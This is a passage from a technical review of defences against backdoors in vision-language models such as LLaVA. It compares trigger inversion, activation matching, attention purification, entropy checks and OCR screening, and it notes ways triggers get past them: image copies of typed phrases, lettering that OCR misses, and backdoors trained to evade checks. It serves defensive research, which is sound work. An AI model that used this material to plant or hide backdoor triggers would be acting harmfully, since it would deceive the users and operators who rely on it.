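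The comparison is less useful for a fine-tuned model, whose weights are supposed to differ from the original. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* that the comparison can still confirm that the fine-tuning service did not change the vision encoder or the main language model. In that case, the backdoor could only be in the parts the service was allowed to train, such as the projector.

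Retraining those parts on clean data may remove the backdoor, but Zhang and colleagues note that this is expensive and often makes the model worse at the task it was fine-tuned for. If the new data contains no triggers, it also doesn't directly train the model to respond to them differently.

### How TIJO searches for a two-part trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates a suspected backdoor. In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) developed a version for AND backdoors and tested it on models from the Dual-Key study, whose triggers combine a word such as "consider" with a patch.

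Searching for one trigger at a time fails on these models. Suppose we test the word "consider" on a set of clean photos. Because the photos don't contain the patch, the model answers normally and "consider" looks no more suspicious than any other word. Searching for the patch with clean questions fails for the same reason. Single-trigger negatives make this failure more likely because they teach the model to ignore each trigger alone.

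TIJO therefore changes both inputs at once:

1. It takes a small set of clean photos and questions and picks one possible answer, such as "wallet".
2. It adds the same word w to every question and the same vector f to the features of all 36 regions that the object detector finds in each photo.
3. It measures the loss, which is low when the model answers "wallet" to every question.
4. It adjusts f to reduce the loss and replaces w with the word that should reduce it most. It repeats this for up to 15 steps.
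5. It runs the same search for every answer the model can give and keeps the lowest loss.
6. A simple classifier, fitted to models already known to be clean or backdoored, judges whether that loss indicates a backdoor.

In symbols, the search for an answer a is

minimise over w and f: average of L(a, M(question + w, features + f)),

where M is the model and L is the loss. Words are discrete, so the search can't move gradually from one to another. Instead it uses the gradient g, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the word's vector e(w), to estimate the effect of switching to another word w′:

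change in loss ≈ (e(w′) − e(w)) · g

Sur and colleagues first tried to search for the patch in pixels. The object detector often picked no region containing the patch, and even when they forced it to, a random starting patch changed the features too little to guide the search. Adding f directly to the features avoids the object detector. Backdoor detection was much worse when they added f to only the top-ranked region instead of all 36.

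The table shows each search's AUC, which measures how well it separated backdoored models from clean ones. AUC is the chance that the search rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trigger in the backdoored models | Text search | Image search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
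| Plain patch only | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch only | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimised patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All two-part triggers | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The joint search was the only one that worked well on two-part triggers. It still raised false alarms, because some clean models also reached a loss near zero. Sur and colleagues call these cases "natural trojans".

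TIJO's method would need changes to work on a modern vision-language model (VLM) such as LLaVA. The models it was tested on choose from a fixed list of answers, so the search can try each one. LLaVA writes free text, so a defender would have to guess what the hidden behaviour might be. The search also returns a feature vector, which may not correspond to any real image. Sur and colleagues reconstructed a patch from this vector, but they did not test words rendered in an image.

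### Two ways to find an OR trigger, and two ways to use it

An OR backdoor should be easier to find, because a search for either trigger can succeed without the other. Sur and colleagues tested no OR models, but their results for single triggers are encouraging, with AUCs of at least 0.98 when the search covered the type of input that contained the trigger.

A joint search over text and images could miss one of the two triggers in an OR backdoor, which fires from either. Once the search has found the trigger word, the loss is already close to zero, so finding the image trigger would barely lower it. A defender should therefore also run the text search with clean images and the image search with clean prompts.

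If the text and image triggers are the same phrase, a defender who finds one also has the other. Someone who discovers that "BadMagic" works in a prompt can draw it in a few hundred images and test whether it works there too. If the triggers are an unrelated word and image patch, finding the word doesn't help the defender find the patch.

Blocking a trigger phrase in one type of input does not stop it from working in the other. If the company in the earlier invoice example blocked the phrase only in typed prompts, all 50 employees and 2,000 suppliers could still trigger the backdoor with an image. Blocking it only in images would stop the suppliers but not the employees, who could still type it.

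Retraining can also leave the backdoor active for images. If the new examples pair the typed phrase with normal answers but never show it in an image, the model can fit them perfectly by losing only the text trigger. The retraining data needs normal answers for the phrase as typed text, in an image, and in both at once.

### Finding prompts close to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to make the backdoor fire, whereas Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for prompts that come close to the trigger without producing the hidden behaviour (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

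They start with a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. For any new prompt, the score is

Σ over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' vectors).

A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the imitation did not learn.

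One of the test models used by Haselhorst and colleagues quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. An AI model wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors, although the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and those about an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.74 above. Neither group meets the trigger condition, but together they suggest that the trigger combines Harry Potter with obsession.

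They also trained versions of this model to evade the check, but this weakened the backdoor. The best of these fired on 48% of triggers, compared with 100% for the original.

The method is less promising for a trigger like "BadMagic". An arbitrary string has no related subjects that could lead a defender to it, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to locate such triggers from ordinary prompts. The method would be better suited to a phrase with a clear meaning. For an OR backdoor, the defender could use the highest-scoring prompts to guess the phrase and then test it in images.

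That second step is a proposal, since the experiments covered only text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A text-only audit would also miss an unrelated image trigger. Extending the method to images would mean matching the two models' vectors on ordinary pictures too, and each audit already requires a fine-tuning run.

### Purifying attention as an input arrives

Zhang and colleagues' defence, CleanSight, checks each input while the model is processing it. They found that an image trigger shifts the language model's attention from the prompt to the image. For one attention head, they measure this as

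S = attention to image tokens ÷ attention to prompt tokens.

CleanSight computes S for every head in three middle layers of LLaVA. It then measures how far these values are from those of 200 clean examples:

d = √ Σ ((S − mean) / standard deviation)²

CleanSight flags an input as suspicious if d is above the 99th percentile for clean examples. It then stops later layers from using any image token that received more than 0.0001 of at least one head's attention.

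The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B with half of the fine-tuning samples poisoned. Across six attacks and four sets of images, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 92.13% and 100% without the defence and at most 4.74% with it. ZIP, a defence that alters the image, left ASRs above 80% for four of the six attacks on the VQAv2 questions.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports in its appendix that, at 1% poisoning, CleanSight reduced the attack success rates (ASRs) of three attacks from 100%, 87.5% and 57.0% to at most 2.7%. On four sizes of Qwen3-VL, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%. When attackers trained their backdoors to avoid unusual attention patterns, the highest ASR after CleanSight was applied was 7.4%.

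All the triggers were in the image, and none was a legible word. They included a small patch, a faint Hello Kitty overlay and a slight warping of the photo. One trigger encoded the string "Stega!!" as an invisible pattern that neither a person nor the model would read as text.

CleanSight would probably not stop a typed trigger. It might flag the input, because d also rises when the prompt receives unusually high attention, but it then removes only image tokens, so the typed word stays in the prompt. If an OR backdoor's phrase is in both the prompt and the image, the typed copy could still fire the backdoor.

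Zhang and colleagues say that performance on clean inputs stays almost identical, which is true for most attacks but not for VLOOD. With VLOOD, the score on OKVQA questions fell from 66.54 to 53.26, and the caption score on Flickr8k fell from 104.16 to 85.91.

False alarms could be especially harmful when the model is reading documents. LLaVA has 576 image tokens, so a head that spreads 6% of its attention evenly over the image puts every token above the 0.0001 threshold. CleanSight may therefore hide most of a flagged image from the later layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this does little harm because earlier layers have already absorbed the image's content. When they pruned every input, the VQAv2 score for the patch-trigger model fell from 62.63 to 52.47. The loss might be greater for a page of small print, where the answer can depend on one digit.

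### Answers that stay the same when the question changes

A model whose answer depends on an image trigger may give the same answer to any question. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a method called Trap on Text, which runs the model once on the original input and once with the same image but every prompt token replaced by a random one.

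Trap on Text first looks for a phrase that appears in both answers. If there is one, it checks whether the model was about equally certain both times. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Clean models usually become less certain when the question turns into nonsense. If H hardly changes and the answers share a phrase, Trap on Text treats the input as triggered.

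Rong and colleagues tested the defence on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, using two sets of questions and poisoning 10% of the training samples. The triggers were a patch and a blended picture, neither of them a rendered word, and the target response was "I can't answer this question." The attack success rate (ASR) was between 91.19% and 100% without the defence and at most 0.30% with it, while accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. When 1% of the samples were poisoned, the ASR on LLaVA with the defence was 4.77% for the patch and 1.67% for the blended picture.

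A rendered word should remain in the image when the prompt changes, so Trap on Text could in principle detect it. A typed trigger disappears along with the rest of the prompt. To cover that case, a defender could keep the prompt and replace the image. The table shows what should happen if the backdoor follows its rule perfectly:

| Rule and triggers present | After replacing the prompt | After replacing the image |
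|---|---|---|
| OR, typed trigger only | Normal answer | Still fires |
| OR, image trigger only | Still fires | Normal answer |
| OR, both | Still fires | Still fires |
| AND, both | Normal answer | Normal answer |

Running both tests would cover every case of an OR backdoor but would miss an AND backdoor. Replacing the image is untested here, and it would cause false alarms whenever the answer doesn't depend on the image, as with a question about the capital of France.

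Rong and colleagues also tested a backdoor that combined an image trigger with an added word such as "banana". Trap on Text reduced its ASR from 32.02% to 4.46% when the image trigger was the patch, and from 21.76% to 0.69% when it was the blended picture. These reductions are hard to explain if the backdoor needed both triggers, because replacing the prompt removes "banana", so the second answer should be normal. The model may have responded mainly to the image, but Rong and colleagues don't report success rates for each trigger alone.

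Trap on Text needs at least two runs per question, which roughly doubles the computation needed to answer. It also works best when the backdoor makes the model output a fixed phrase. If a backdoor instead makes the model treat every photo as the Mona Lisa, the model could give a different answer to each question, and the first check could miss the backdoor.

### Reading the image before the model does

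The most direct defence against written triggers is to extract the text from each image with optical character recognition (OCR) and screen it like a typed prompt. If "BadMagic" is on the blocklist, the system then rejects it whether it is typed or written in an image. The filter should ignore spaces and capitals, since OCR software might read the word as "Bad Magic".

This is a proposal, and none of the defence studies described here tests it against a backdoor.

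A blocklist only works for known triggers. To catch unknown ones, a filter would have to flag unusual strings, but ordinary documents are full of them. An invoice number or a product code can look as strange as "BadMagic". The filter would also miss a trigger made of everyday words.

Documents also contain far more words than most prompts. Suppose the screen wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 words, independently of one another. It would flag

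1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.2% of 20-word prompts, but
1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% of 500-word pages.

A company that processes 10,000 such pages a day would get about 490 false alarms. Rejecting those pages would interrupt work, and blurring the flagged words could remove the number the user asked about. Blurring all text would avoid having to decide which words are suspicious, but the model could no longer read documents.

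The OCR software also has to read text at least as well as the model does. If the model can read faint or tilted lettering that the software misses, an attacker can write the trigger that way to get past the screen. OCR would not detect a patch or any other trigger without words.

### Suppressing the heads that read words

Another option is to leave the image unchanged and make the model worse at reading text in it. Dyslexify does this in CLIP by switching off attention heads. Hufe and colleagues released the altered models for uses where manipulation through text is a greater risk than losing the ability to read it. Their example is diagnosing skin lesions, which rarely requires reading.

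This too is only a proposal as a defence against backdoors. It would probably do little in LLaVA-type models, because Dyslexify leaves the vectors of individual image squares unchanged, and Liu, Ye and colleagues gained little by suppressing similar heads inside VLMs.

A stronger version that blocked words from every image token might disable a rendered trigger, but it would also stop the model from reading receipts, signs and screenshots. The typed trigger would still work. An image trigger that the model had learned as a shape would also still work if the remaining heads carried information about that shape.

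### Keeping images and text apart

In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as a defence, because it keeps image vectors out of the prompt's sequence and should make it harder for an image to imitate a typed trigger.

The preliminary result for Llama-3.2 supports this, but the test included no words drawn in images, and the model learned the backdoor only from typed text. An attacker who trains on poisoned images could still teach the model an image trigger, because the model needs cross-attention to carry information from the image.

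Wang and colleagues acknowledge that cross-attention may reduce performance and flexibility, and that attackers could target the attention layers directly. The developer also has to choose cross-attention, since a company can't easily change the design of a model it has already bought. A cross-attention model can keep its ability to read documents, but that ability could also let through a trigger drawn as text in an image.

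### A four-cell test with controls

Once a defender has a candidate phrase, they can test whether it works from text, images or both. They run the suspect model with the phrase in neither input, in the text only, in the image only and in both, and do the same with a clean model, ideally one fine-tuned in the same way without the poisoned samples. The same test can check a defence on a model with a known backdoor.

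The test also needs a similar harmless phrase as a control, such as "BadMarket" if the trigger is "BadMagic". In each of the four cells, the prompt contains one of these phrases and the image contains one too, always in the same font, size and position. Every cell has the same amount of text, so a difference between cells can't be due to the presence of lettering alone. A separate run with neither phrase would show whether the control itself has an effect.

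Suppose that a tester runs 300 inputs in each cell and gets these invented results:

| Phrase in the prompt | Phrase in the image | Suspect model fires | Clean model fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Control | 1% | 1% |
| Trigger | Control | 98% | 1% |
| Control | Trigger | 40% | 2% |
| Trigger | Trigger | 98% | 2% |

To estimate the effect of the drawn trigger, subtract the control rate in each model and then subtract the clean model's result from the suspect's:

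(40% − 1%) − (2% − 1%) = 38 percentage points

The same calculation gives 97 points for the typed trigger. The backdoor therefore fires from either input, but much less reliably from images. Testing only the condition in the bottom row would have shown the 98% but not this difference.

After applying a defence, the tester should repeat all four tests (no trigger, text only, image only, and both), because the defence may work against one trigger but not the other. For example, a filter that removes only the typed phrase might cut the backdoor's success rate with both triggers from 98% to 40%, while leaving the rate with the image trigger alone unchanged at 40%.

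The "both" cell is necessary even when each trigger works alone, because the triggers can interfere with each other, as they did in some of the models in *Under the Skin*.

A result of zero also tells the tester less when fewer inputs are tested. If the backdoor fires on none of 300 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/300). With only 20 inputs, it could be as high as about 14%. The tester should also check that the model can transcribe the phrase from the images.
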